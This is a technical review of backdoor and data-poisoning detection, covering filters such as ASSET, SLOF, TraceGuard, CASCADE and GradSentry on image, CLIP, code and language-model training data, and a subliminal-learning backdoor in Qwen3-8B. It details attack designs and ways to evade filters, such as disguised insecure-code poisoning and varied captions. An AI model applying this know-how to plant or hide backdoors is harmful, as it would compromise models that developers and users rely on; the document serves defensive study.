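Two of the three self-supervised attacks, which used a checkerboard and a coloured square as triggers, barely worked. They poisoned half of one class, or 5% of the data, but fewer than 10% of triggered test images were classified as the target class. Pan and colleagues point out that a detector has very little to find when a model hardly responds to the trigger. Missing that poison also does little harm.

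The third attack, CTRL, hides a faint frequency pattern in 1% of the images, and it succeeded 81% of the time. Beatrix found 73% of CTRL's poison, slightly more than its average when training from scratch, and filtering with it cut the attack success rate to 17%. The drop in Beatrix's average from 70% to 26% therefore comes entirely from the two attacks that barely worked. Weak attacks don't explain the poor results of spectral signatures and SPECTRE, which found only 1.2% and 0.4% of CTRL's poison.

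That result comes from one effective attack, on one small dataset, with one small network and one pretraining method. Pan and colleagues also tested ASSET more widely, with four pretraining methods and with a vision transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. ASSET detected between 88.6% and 98.8% of the poisoned samples in that subset, but they didn't run the older detectors on it.

The fine-tuning averages are misleading in the opposite direction, because they leave out two attacks that the from-scratch averages include. One is Narcissus, a clean-label attack with only 25 poisoned images, on which six of the seven earlier detectors found nothing. The other is WaNet, which warps images slightly, and SPECTRE found only 1% of its poisoned images. Without these attacks, SPECTRE's average went from 68% to 70% and STRIP's from 40% to 55%, as if fine-tuning made no difference or even helped.

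Pan and colleagues ran two attacks in both regimes at the same 20% poison rate, which allows a fairer comparison. BadNets pastes a patch onto the image, and Blended overlays a faint pattern over the whole image. The from-scratch figures below are calculated from how many of the 10,000 poisoned images each filter missed.

| Detection rate (%) | BadNets, from scratch | BadNets, fine-tuning | Blended, from scratch | Blended, fine-tuning |
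|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 89.1 | 21.6 | 96.9 | 0.6 |
| Spectral signatures | 91.8 | 82.3 | 97.7 | 11.6 |
| SPECTRE | 98.3 | 85.1 | 99.7 | 68.5 |
| Beatrix | 98.9 | 64.4 | 99.7 | 13.1 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 54.1 | 59.8 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| STRIP | 96.7 | 92.3 | 83.3 | 67.1 |
| Confusion training | 99.8 | 94.6 | 63.4 | 0.0 |
| ASSET | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.9 | 99.2 |

Anti-backdoor learning missed about half of the poisoned inputs in either regime. Every other earlier detector, including SPECTRE and STRIP, did worse under fine-tuning on both attacks.

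The losses are much larger for Blended, possibly because of the training procedure. In the Blended tests, the developer fine-tuned only the final layer, so the representations came from an encoder that had never trained on the trigger. In the BadNets tests, every layer changed, so the network could learn to represent the trigger separately. Pan and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a pretrained network already has good features for ordinary images. In their plots, poisoned and clean samples overlapped more in the pretrained network than in one trained from scratch. The comparison is imperfect because the trigger and the extent of fine-tuning changed together, and the fine-tuning set was about a tenth the size of the original training set.

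The ranking of the detectors also changed when Pan and colleagues repeated the four fine-tuning attacks on STL-10, another image collection, using a small vision transformer. Confusion training's average rose from 64% to 94%, and SPECTRE's fell from 70% to 39%. A developer who chose a detector based on one of these tests could easily have chosen badly for the other.

### How ASSET forces the poison apart

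ASSET trains a detector specifically to make poisoned samples look different from clean ones, whereas the older filters train a model in the usual way and rely on that difference appearing on its own. ASSET needs a small base set of clean images, 1,000 in most of the tests, which don't need labels.

Let *f*(*x*) be the detector's *k* outputs for an image *x*, and let f̄(*x*) be their average. The loss is the variance of the outputs:

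L(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ (*f*ᵢ(*x*) − f̄(*x*))²

Outputs of (2, 2, 2) have a loss of 0, and outputs of (6, 0, 0) have a loss of 8. If *B* is the clean base set and *D* the suspect training set, the detector's weights θ should minimise

average of L over *B* − average of L over *D*

Training alternates between lowering the loss on a batch of base images, which flattens their outputs, and raising it on a batch from the suspect set. Clean images in the suspect set resemble the base images, so the two steps roughly cancel for them. Poisoned images resemble nothing in the base set, so only the second step affects them, and their loss rises. Each image's loss then serves as its suspicion score.

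This simple version works poorly when poison is rare, because a batch may contain only one or two poisoned images, and the step that raises the average loss then acts mostly on clean ones. Long training is also a problem, because a large network can memorise which set each image came from.

ASSET therefore selects the images most likely to be poisoned in each batch before it raises the loss. It takes features from a model trained on the poisoned data and uses them to train a tiny network to tell base images from suspect-set images. Clean images appear in both sets, so the network can confidently classify only the poisoned ones. ASSET then raises the loss only on the images that the network most confidently assigns to the suspect set. With 5% BadNets poison, ASSET found 39.0% of the poisoned images and flagged 37.3% of the clean ones without this selection step. With it, ASSET found 99.5%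 of the poisoned images.

To set the final threshold, ASSET sets aside the half of the data with the highest loss, fits a Gaussian to the rest, and flags every sample that is extremely unlikely under that Gaussian. The defender doesn't need to know the poison rate, as long as it is below half.

ASSET's weak point is its base set, which must be almost free of poison and come from roughly the same distribution as the training data. Its size matters little, since ten clean images were enough to find 98.2% of the BadNets poison. With one poisoned image in a base set of 1,000, the detection rate was 85.4%, and with ten it was 0.16%. When Pan and colleagues used traffic signs as the base set for CIFAR-10, ASSET found no poison and flagged every clean image. A representative base set is much harder to assemble for images and captions from the whole web than for ten kinds of everyday object.

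### Why rare poison stands out in CLIP

Pan and colleagues left out CLIP because captions supervise its training. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. Surprisingly, general-purpose outlier detectors, some of them more than two decades old, beat the methods designed to detect backdoors.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that place their embeddings in a shared space. Training proceeds in batches of *N* image–caption pairs. Let *s*ⱼₖ be the similarity between image *j* and caption *k*, and let τ be a learned number that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar candidates. The loss is

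−(1/2*N*) Σⱼ [ log( exp(*s*ⱼⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ⱼₖ/τ) ) + log( exp(*s*ⱼⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖⱼ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm rewards the model for placing each image closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second rewards it for placing each caption closer to its own image than to the other images. The formula doesn't include classes. To classify a picture after training, a user compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest.

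In the basic attack, the attacker pastes a 16 × 16 pixel patch onto some training images and gives them captions about bananas. Huang and colleagues trained CLIP models on the 2.3 million image–caption pairs they could still download from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. Poisoning 0.01% of the data, or about 230 pairs, was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

Training moves the embeddings of images with the patch close together and away from the clean data. In a random batch of 1,024 pairs at this poison rate, a poisoned image has about a 90% chance of being the only one in the batch. Its nearest neighbours are then clean images some distance away, while a clean image usually has similar clean images nearby. Unlike spectral signatures, a detector that uses only each sample's nearest neighbours doesn't need the poison to add much to the overall variance.

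Let *k*-dist(*q*) be the distance from a point *q* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. This number can serve as a suspicion score by itself. The simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, compares it with the same distance for each of the neighbours:

SLOF(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σₒ *k*-dist(*q*) / *k*-dist(*o*)

where *o* runs over the *k* nearest neighbours of *q*. If a poisoned image's 16th neighbour is at distance 0.9, and each neighbour has its own 16th neighbour at distance 0.3, the score is 3. A clean image among evenly spaced clean images scores about 1. A third score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each ratio to a power that depends on the estimated number of dimensions in which the data varies nearby. None of the three needs labels or trusted samples. Huang and colleagues used *k* = 16 and compared each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs.

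Isolation can't be the whole explanation, though. At a poison rate of 1%, such a batch contains about 20 poisoned images, and at 5% it contains about 100. All 16 of a poisoned image's nearest neighbours could then be poisoned too, yet SLOF's AUC was 100% at the lower rate and 99.9% at the higher. The poisoned region must also be sparser than the clean regions around it, as Huang and colleagues describe it. SLOF's AUC dropped sharply only at a poison rate of 10%, to 63.0%. Increasing *k* to 256 raised the AUC to nearly 100%.

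### Results on two encoders

Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks on two kinds of image encoder, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). A vision transformer splits an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence. Poison rates ranged from 0.01% to 0.1%. Each table cell gives the ResNet-50 figure first and the ViT-B/16 figure second. The first column of figures shows attack success rates and the others show AUCs, all in percent.

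| Attack | Attack success | Anti-backdoor learning | Cognitive distillation | SafeCLIP | *k*-dist | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 / 99.8 | 27.9 / 29.2 | 97.2 / 8.4 | 83.4 / 85.9 | 99.8 / 98.5 | 99.9 / 96.4 |
| Patch, clean-label | 95.0 / 19.0 | 63.5 / 57.8 | 48.7 / 50.3 | 46.9 / 44.2 | 96.8 / 69.2 | 97.1 / 71.5 |
| Photo filter | 78.7 / 41.4 | 61.7 / 58.9 | 98.3 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 61.8 | 99.5 / 99.1 | 99.6 / 97.7 |
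| Warping | 83.8 / 12.2 | 56.1 / 34.5 | 99.2 / 45.7 | 85.8 / 84.6 | 99.8 / 98.5 | 99.9 / 96.6 |
| Blended picture | 75.9 / 95.8 | 60.1 / 65.4 | 99.6 / 96.4 | 57.0 / 47.6 | 99.8 / 99.7 | 99.9 / 88.4 |
| Wave pattern | 67.3 / 82.9 | 56.9 / 57.2 | 99.1 / 80.1 | 82.2 / 61.4 | 99.7 / 99.3 | 99.7 / 97.3 |
| Generated pattern | 98.3 / 13.2 | 58.9 / 29.2 | 97.6 / 77.9 | 84.3 / 83.4 | 99.9 / 91.2 | 99.9 / 94.4 |
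| Three triggers, one target | 79.5 / 28.5 | 47.3 / 23.9 | 99.3 / 61.9 | 81.0 / 82.1 | 99.6 / 95.5 | 99.7 / 96.6 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7 / 36.2 | 53.2 / 30.3 | 95.3 / 51.7 | 78.1 / 79.6 | 98.5 / 78.3 | 98.7 / 86.2 |
| One chosen image, no trigger | 100.0 / 100.0 | 55.4 / 58.8 | 100.0 / 54.6 | 81.7 / 92.0 | 100.0 / 95.7 | 100.0 / 98.5 |

Anti-backdoor learning relies on poisoned samples having low loss early in training. In these tests, the method performed close to chance on most attacks and scored well below 50% on the patch, where poisoned pairs usually had a higher loss than clean ones. Huang and colleagues add that the loss on any one pair is noisy in contrastive training because it depends on which other pairs are in the batch.

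Cognitive distillation is the strongest example of a classifier method that also works on image–text models. On ResNet-50, its AUC was above 95% for nine of the ten attacks. It failed on the clean-label attack, which adds the trigger patch only to images whose captions already mention bananas. Huang and colleagues suggest that because these captions vary, the model has no single strong keyword to associate with the trigger, which may disrupt the method's search for a mask.

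Cognitive distillation normally flags images with unusually small masks, but Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images needed larger masks on CLIP, so they reversed the score. The reversed score gave an AUC of about 97% for the patch on ResNet-50 but 8.4% on ViT-B/16. The original score would have given about 3% and 92% respectively. The right direction apparently depends on the encoder. Researchers who know which samples are poisoned can determine it, but a defender with an unlabelled dataset can't.

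The outlier scores never needed reversing, but they weakened on ViT-B/16 too. Some of those weak results hardly matter because the attack had mostly failed. The clean-label patch, for example, worked on only 19% of triggered images. The result for the blended-picture trigger is more worrying, since the attack succeeded 95.8% of the time and SLOF's AUC was 88.4%. To catch 95% of that poison, SLOF would also flag 62.7% of the clean pairs, while the simpler *k*-dist would flag 0.07%.

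To avoid this problem, Huang and colleagues propose filtering the data with a ResNet-50 model, then training the desired encoder on what remains. They report SLOF's false alarm rate at 95% detection for nine of the attacks on ResNet-50. The rate was 0.3% or less for seven of them, 4.4% for three triggers with several targets, and 11.2% for the clean-label patch.

 

SafeCLIP, from *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), is the only method in the table designed for CLIP. It sorts the data during training by how well each image matches its caption. According to *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), it trains the two encoders separately, then together, and then fits a mixture of Gaussian curves to separate safe pairs from suspect ones. At first SafeCLIP treats only 1% of the pairs as safe and applies the image–caption loss to those alone. It trains on the images and captions of the other pairs separately and enlarges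 the safe set as training continues. Its detection step had AUCs between 46% and 86% on ResNet-50, with the worst results on the photo filter and the clean-label patch. The clean-label result makes sense because those captions match their images.

### Removing the outliers and retraining

The outlier scores are also quick to compute. On four Nvidia A100 GPUs, scoring CC3M took about 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 hours for anti-backdoor learning and 11.2 hours for cognitive distillation. These times exclude pretraining the model that supplies the embeddings, which the defender must do on the poisoned data before finding the poison. Pretraining took roughly 100 GPU-hours per attack, compared with about one GPU-hour for scoring.

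Huang and colleagues then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained CLIP from scratch on the rest. The attack success rate fell to 0.6% or less for seven of nine attacks, but was 9.6% for the photo-filter attack and 15.0% for the attack using three triggers with several targets. When they added a second training objective that uses nearest neighbours, no attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. With SafeCLIP, trained on the unfiltered data, the photo-filter attack still succeeded 54.5% of the time and the attack on one chosen image 100% of the time.

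Removing 10% of the data discards about 230,000 pairs to eliminate at most 2,300 poisoned ones. Accuracy on ImageNet nevertheless changed by no more than about one percentage point, partly because many outliers were junk, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available. The outliers also included a repeated picture that seems to act as an accidental backdoor. But these models classified only about 17% of ImageNet pictures correctly to begin with, and average accuracy on common objects wouldn't show the loss of a rare topic. Removing 1% of the data was enough for the patch.

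With ResNet-50, the results were similar on two other web datasets, CC12M and RedCaps. SLOF's AUC was at least 97% on every attack except the clean-label patch (89.7% on CC12M and 89.3% on RedCaps) and the ordinary patch on RedCaps (93.7%). Huang and colleagues didn't report ViT-B/16 results for these datasets.

### Newer filters and a conflicting result

Two filters from 2026 use public pretrained encoders, so they don't require training on poisoned data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) had already used CLIP as an outside reference to clean a classifier's training data. It flags images for which CLIP's prediction is uncertain and the suspect classifier's is confident.

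Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, start from the idea that a small set of poisoned pairs has to push the model in a common direction, and that this should leave some pattern in the data. One of their six measurements takes an image's ten nearest neighbours and checks whether their captions resemble its own:

S(*i*) = (1/*k*) Σⱼ ⟨*e*(*y*ᵢ), *e*(*y*ⱼ)⟩

Here *e*(*y*ᵢ) is the embedding of the caption of image *i*, and *j* runs over the image's *k* nearest neighbours. A low value is suspicious. Other measurements detect phrases that recur across the dataset, or a phrase whose removal makes a caption fit its neighbours better. TraceGuard turns the measurements into five rankings, searches for samples near the top of several, and chooses how much data to remove without knowing the poison rate.

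Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. After retraining, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 configurations. In one attack through captions, the success rate stayed at about 94% even though TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned samples.

In the same experiments, Li and colleagues report that the local outlier detector flagged 4.8% of the patch-poisoned pairs and 4.95% of the clean pairs, which is no better than chance. This contradicts Huang and colleagues, who found that it caught 95% of the patch poison with a false alarm rate of about 0.3%. One difference is that Li and colleagues used 100,000 pairs from CC3M, while Huang and colleagues used 2.3 million. The chance-level result could also mean that the encoder hadn't learned the trigger, since the detector works only if the trigger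 has moved the poisoned images away from the rest. Neither result is a safe guide to how the detector would perform on a new dataset until someone repeats both set-ups side by side.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, report much better results for the outlier method, but their figures are inconclusive. Four of the AUCs they list for DAO are identical to those that Huang and colleagues published for ViT-B/16, although the new tests supposedly used ResNet-50 and a different poison rate. Their results for patch poison are also inconsistent. They report that DAO has a false alarm rate of 2.06% when it catches all the poison, which implies an AUC of at least 97.9%, but they list 95.3%.

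Their own filter, CASCADE, works in two stages. It first uses a captioning model to estimate what each image's caption should be like, and treats the 100 pairs whose captions differ most from the estimate as probable poison. It then flags other pairs with captions similar to those 100. With 0.5% of CC3M poisoned, CASCADE could catch all the poison at an average false alarm rate of 5.8%. The second stage works because attackers usually write many similar captions about one target, which helps group the poisoned pairs much as a shared class label does in a classifier's training data. When the researchers optimised the trigger and varied the captions to evade CASCADE, the false alarm rate rose to 11.4%.

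TraceGuard depends on repetition too, and varied wording hurt it more. In an attack triggered by text, two alternative phrasings cut its detection rate from 100% to 12.7%. It also removed 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets, and 20% in a clean dataset drawn from mixed sources. Its most serious weakness may be rare poison. Against BadCLIP++, an attack designed to be stealthy, it missed the poison at all four rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tried. Huang and colleagues consider rates above 5% highly unlikely in a real web dataset.

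## Controlled tests on the fine-tuning data of language models

Captions about the same target tend to resemble one another, which helps a filter find poisoned image–text pairs. The fine-tuning data of a language model can contain similar repetition. It usually consists of prompts paired with answers, and an attacker who wants the model to give one particular answer has to plant that answer many times. Most of the tests below use this kind of attack. An attacker who varies the answers, or who wants to give the model a general tendency instead of a particular sentence to repeat, may be much harder to catch.

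### Classifier filters on models of code

Some early tests of the classifier filters used models that read or write computer code. In *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations*, Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CodeBERT, a small pretrained model of code, to decide whether a program has a defect, a task close to image classification. They used renamed variables as triggers, and the backdoor worked on 99.2% of triggered programs. They then grouped each layer's activations into 50 clusters. In the lower six layers, triggered programs spread across all the clusters. In the upper six, a large share of them fell into a single cluster, which didn't happen in a model fine-tuned on clean data. This is about the easiest case for detection, though, because the triggered programs share a label as well as a visible trigger.

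Poison is harder to detect in code-completion training data because the data has no labels. In 2020, researchers tested activation clustering and spectral signatures on two code-completion models and let the defender calibrate both filters with some of the attacker's files. Even so, the filters flagged a large part of the legitimate code, and spectral signatures often missed much of the poison.

Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, had more success with spectral signatures. Their attacks make a model suggest insecure code in files that contain a trigger, such as a comment with the words "See licence.txt". In such a file, the attacker wants the model to suggest the function "send_file", which can let outsiders read private files, instead of a safer one. An attacker who plants the insecure code directly risks detection. Semgrep, a program that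 searches code for known security flaws, flagged 1,120 of 2,800 files poisoned this way with "send_file", and most of the files poisoned with other kinds of insecure code.

The researchers therefore disguised the poisoned lines. One poisoned file contains "licence.tab" and "send_base", and each of the others contains a different pair of words. The model learns the rule that links the two words in a pair. When it is later given the real "licence.txt", it applies the rule and writes "send_file", which no poisoned file needs to contain. Semgrep found none of the disguised lines.

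Rubel and colleagues then ran spectral signatures on a model with 350 million parameters. Their published rates imply that about 2.5% of the training files were poisoned, so a filter that discarded 2% of the files could catch at most 79% of the poison. Spectral signatures caught more than half of the poison in all nine attacks that planted a particular piece of insecure code, and discarding roughly 3% of the files was enough to catch 80%. The last poisoned files were sometimes much harder to find, and in one attack the defender would have had to discard 85% of the data to remove them all. The attacks relied on many slightly altered copies of a few original files, and the researchers note that removing near-duplicates would be another defence.

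Spectral signatures did much worse on the tenth attack, whose trigger is a comment that ends in two numbers. The numbers point to words further down in the file, and the model learns to write those words, so the planted output changes from file to file. Discarding 2% of the files caught 31% of this poison, but catching 80% required discarding 67% of the files. Random selection would have required discarding 80%, so the filter was barely better than chance for most of the poison.

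The changing output may have hidden the poison, but the attack was also weak. At a similar poison rate, it succeeded at most 23.4% of the time on this model. As with the two weak attacks on image encoders, the model may not have learned the backdoor well enough for the poison to be detectable.

How well spectral signatures work depends on their settings, even when the attack always aims for the same output. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested them on models that summarise code, with the same false summary attached to every poisoned function. The original filter scores each sample along a single direction, while versions for code usually use ten. Across 252 combinations of settings and attacks, other settings did better than the usual ones on six of the nine attacks. In one attack with 5% poison, the trigger still worked every time under the usual settings, but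 only 4.3% of the time under the best ones.

No setting was best at every poison rate. At 1% poison, the attack success rate averaged 10.8% with ten or more directions, compared with 97.8% with fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but most settings failed. A defender who doesn't know the poison rate therefore can't tell which setting to use. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, one of three triggers still worked every time at 1% poison, even with the tuned filter.

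In the same tests, a filter's detection rate was a weak predictor of how well it disabled the backdoor, with a rank correlation of only 0.31. The share of clean samples in the data that the filter kept was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. However, a real defender can't calculate that share, because doing so requires knowing which samples are poisoned. Researchers know this because they planted the poison themselves.

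### Vulnerable code without a trigger

Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested poisoned data that has no trigger. Each training pair is a description of a programming task and Python code that performs it. The attacker leaves the description unchanged but replaces secure code with code that does the same job and has a security flaw. The poisoned pairs share no special word or style, and they cover several kinds of flaw. The attacker wants the model to write insecure code for similar tasks.

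Improta fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5 on about 1,200 pairs. CodeT5+ and AST-T5 have a little over 220 million parameters each. The share of poisoned pairs rose from 0% to 20% in steps of 60 pairs. Improta tested two detection methods that use the models' representations, spectral signatures and activation clustering, and one that scans the code itself, Semgrep. The table shows F1 scores in percent. The scores for spectral signatures are from CodeT5+, the model on which that method worked best. The last column shows the score for flagging every pair, which catches all the poison but has a precision equal to the poison rate.

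| Poisoned pairs | Spectral signatures | Semgrep | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 40 | 10 |
| 10% | 21 | 57 | 18 |
| 15% | 31 | 64 | 26 |
| 20% | 34 | 70 | 33 |

At a 20% poisoning rate, half of the pairs that spectral signatures flagged were poisoned, but the method caught only a quarter of the poisoned pairs. Its F1 score never exceeded 17% on AST-T5 or 7% on CodeBERT. Activation clustering's F1 score peaked at 34% on CodeT5+ and 40% on AST-T5. The method was also erratic on clean data, where one version flagged 61% of the pairs.

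Semgrep did best because it looks for the flaw itself rather than for the poison's effect on the model. It found about 60% of the poisoned pairs at every poison rate, but it also flagged about 8% of the pairs in a clean dataset. Some of those false alarms may do little harm, since a developer probably doesn't want accidental flaws in the training data either. But the disguise that Rubel and colleagues used would defeat this kind of check.

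The experiment used small models and a very small dataset. Improta measured how closely the generated code matched a reference solution, not how often the poisoned models wrote insecure code, so it isn't clear how much harm the missed poison did. Still, the result is to be expected, because both classifier filters look for a group of samples that the model treats differently, and nothing in this attack would lead the model to form one.

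### Three filters for question answering

Results on question answering look far better. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three filters on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 training samples each. In the main tests, they poisoned 10% of the samples and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used four triggers: rare letter combinations such as "cf", a fixed sentence about a 3D film, words placed in several parts of the prompt at once, and prompts rewritten in the style of the Bible.

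Of the three filters, CUBE is the most similar to activation clustering. It groups the samples by their hidden states, the internal vectors that a model trained on the suspect data computes for each sample. Its clustering algorithm looks for dense regions, so the defender doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

GraCeFul groups the samples by their gradients instead. For each prompt and answer, it calculates how training on the sample would change the output layer, the final weights that turn the model's internal state into next-word probabilities. It then applies a cosine transform, which separates slow variation across the gradient from fast variation, and keeps only part of the result. Finally, it splits the samples into two clusters and flags the smaller one.

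GradSentry, the filter that Zhao and colleagues propose, doesn't compare samples with one another when it scores them. It works in five steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on one sample with respect to the output layer. This is a matrix, and the filter keeps an eighth of its rows and an eighth of its columns.
2. Find the *k* largest singular values of this matrix, σ₁ to σₖ, with *k* = 16. They measure how strongly the gradient pushes in each of 16 perpendicular directions.
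3. Divide each value by their sum, so that *p*ⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σₖ).
4. Calculate the normalised entropy H = −(1/log *k*) Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ.
5. Look at the distribution of H over the whole dataset and place the threshold at the lowest point between its two peaks. If there aren't two clear peaks, use 0.7. Flag every sample above the threshold.

H is 0 if the gradient lies in a single direction and 1 if it is spread equally over all 16. If four singular values are equal and the rest are zero, H is log 4 / log 16, or 0.5. Zhao and colleagues expect clean samples to score low because they mostly reinforce directions the model has already learned. From a poisoned sample, the model has to learn the link between trigger and output as well as the normal task, which should spread the gradient over more directions.

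The next table averages their results over the four triggers. Each cell gives the detection rate first and the F1 score second, in percent.

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100.0 / 51.7 | 89.1 / 94.2 | 100.0 / 71.4 |
| FreebaseQA | 100.0 / 38.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.9 |
| CoQA | 99.3 / 37.0 | 99.6 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.7 |
| Natural Questions | 100.0 / 53.9 | 99.1 / 99.5 | 100.0 / 97.6 |
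| All 16 settings | 99.8 / 45.4 | 96.9 / 98.4 | 100.0 / 92.1 |

GradSentry found every poisoned sample in all 16 settings. GraCeFul missed some but flagged fewer clean samples, which gave it the higher average F1 score. CUBE also found nearly every poisoned sample, but on FreebaseQA about three-quarters of the samples it flagged were clean.

All three filters disabled the backdoors. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on the filtered data, none succeeded more than 0.3% of the time, including on WebQA, where GraCeFul left 35 to 39 poisoned samples in place.

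The filters differed more on datasets without poison. On average, GradSentry kept 97.2% of the clean samples, GraCeFul 79.4% and CUBE 73.4%. GraCeFul discarded nearly half of the clean WebQA data because, like activation clustering, it looks for a smaller cluster to flag even when there is no poison. GradSentry's advantage also grew as poison became scarcer. At poison rates of 5% or less, it still caught all the poison, and its average F1 score of 82.4% was well above those of the other two.

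The entropy score may owe some of its success to the length of the answers. Zhao and colleagues write the gradient of the output layer as a sum over the tokens of the text:

*G* = Σₜ (*q*ₜ − *e*ₜ) *h*ₜᵀ

Here *q*ₜ contains the model's predicted probabilities at position *t*, *e*ₜ marks the actual next token, and *h*ₜ is the model's internal state. Each token adds at most one new direction. If the loss covers only the answer, a two-token answer can have at most two nonzero singular values, so H can't exceed log 2 / log 16, or 0.25. Many answers in these datasets are short, and the attack adds a whole phrase to them, so a poisoned answer could score higher just because it is longer. Length would help less with a dataset of essays or computer programs, where clean answers are also long.

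### The same output in every attack

Every attack in these tests makes the model add the same phrase to its answer, an invitation to click a malicious link "for more information". The trigger seems to affect detection much less. On any one dataset, GradSentry's F1 score differed by less than four percentage points between the four triggers, even though a rare token is easy to spot and a biblical style is not. For a filter that uses the gradient of the output layer, the poisoned samples have the fixed phrase in common, much as those in a poisoned image dataset share a target class.

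Zhao and colleagues also tested GradSentry against an attacker who knows how it works. The attacker padded the prompt with ordinary sentences and began the answer with half or more of the correct response. GradSentry still caught all the poisoned examples. But the attacker always used the same malicious phrase, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the phrase varied.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, built a filter, RFTC, that uses the repeated output to find poisoned samples. They worked mainly with Chinese–English translation and added a sentence such as "Get out of my way!" to the poisoned translations. RFTC first translates each text with a small, separate model. It treats a sample as suspicious if any sentence in the training answer shares too little wording with that translation.

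The second stage represents each suspicious answer by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the data. It groups the answers with *k*-means, treats the most scattered cluster as clean and flags the others. In the translation tests, RFTC caught between 96% and 99.8% of the poison with a false alarm rate that rounds to zero, and no attack succeeded afterwards. Because the second stage does little more than count words, a defender who expects a repeated sentence hardly needs to examine a neural network's internals to find it.

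GraCeFul did worse on the same data. Its detection rate ranged from 34% to 100% in six tests, and in three of them the backdoor still worked more than 60% of the time after filtering. Chen and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but their lower poisoning rates plausibly explain the difference. Their attacks poisoned 1%, 2% or 5% of the data, depending on the trigger, instead of 10%. GraCeFul caught at least 97.6% of the poisoned examples at the 5% rate but was unreliable at 1% and 2%. A clustering filter can apparently miss rare poison even when the poisoned examples share an output.

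An attacker can plant a type of content instead of a fixed phrase. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned samples to 1,000 clean ones from 20 other tasks. The poisoned samples asked for a poem or a story, and the answers mentioned, for example, a year or a country in Central America. In the "category" version of the attack, each answer could mention any member of the category, so the planted word could change from sample to sample. The attack used no trigger phrase, because the task itself activated the behaviour.

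The tests covered 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. For 11 of them, the most effective version of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. The highest rate, 91.5%, came from a category attack that used years. When the attack used people's names, a fixed name worked much better than a varying one. On unrelated tasks, the planted content appeared in less than 0.5% of answers on average.

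Sun and colleagues measured the attack and its side effects but didn't test how well filters find the ten samples. RFTC would probably have trouble detecting them from word counts, since a story set in 1874 and another set in 1932 needn't share any unusual words. A clustering filter might well find them, because they were the only examples of their task in the training data, but it would be just as likely to flag ten examples of any other rare task.

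### Poison that no single sample reveals

A reader who knows what to look for can find clues even in varied outputs, such as a security flaw or an odd mention of Guatemala. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, individual samples contain no such clues. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then writes something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences, and the researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picks up the obsession with cats.

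Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in an open-weight Qwen model. It requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model, which limits an attacker's choices. It may also depend on the developer's training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) also saw the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, but in most of those runs it disappeared later in training.

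Clarke and colleagues turned subliminal learning into a backdoor. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, all of them plain lists of whole numbers. The same model, without the instruction, wrote further lists for users with other names or none. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on different mixtures and asked them ordinary questions:

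| Training data | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists, repeated for as many steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| Twenty times as many poisoned lists | At most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones | 72% |

Adding clean data made the backdoor work in this test, although clean data normally dilutes poison or makes no difference. The model trained on the largest mixture never answered other users in German. With a fixed total of 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and vanished when all of them were.

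Clarke and colleagues propose that the poisoned lists alone are ambiguous because every one combines the task of continuing numbers with the name Michael. Training can link the German influence to either, and linking it to the task takes less adjustment to the model. An ordinary chat doesn't involve that task, so the influence doesn't appear. The clean lists involve the same task without the influence, which leaves only the name to explain it.

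They put this into a simple regression model. The fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

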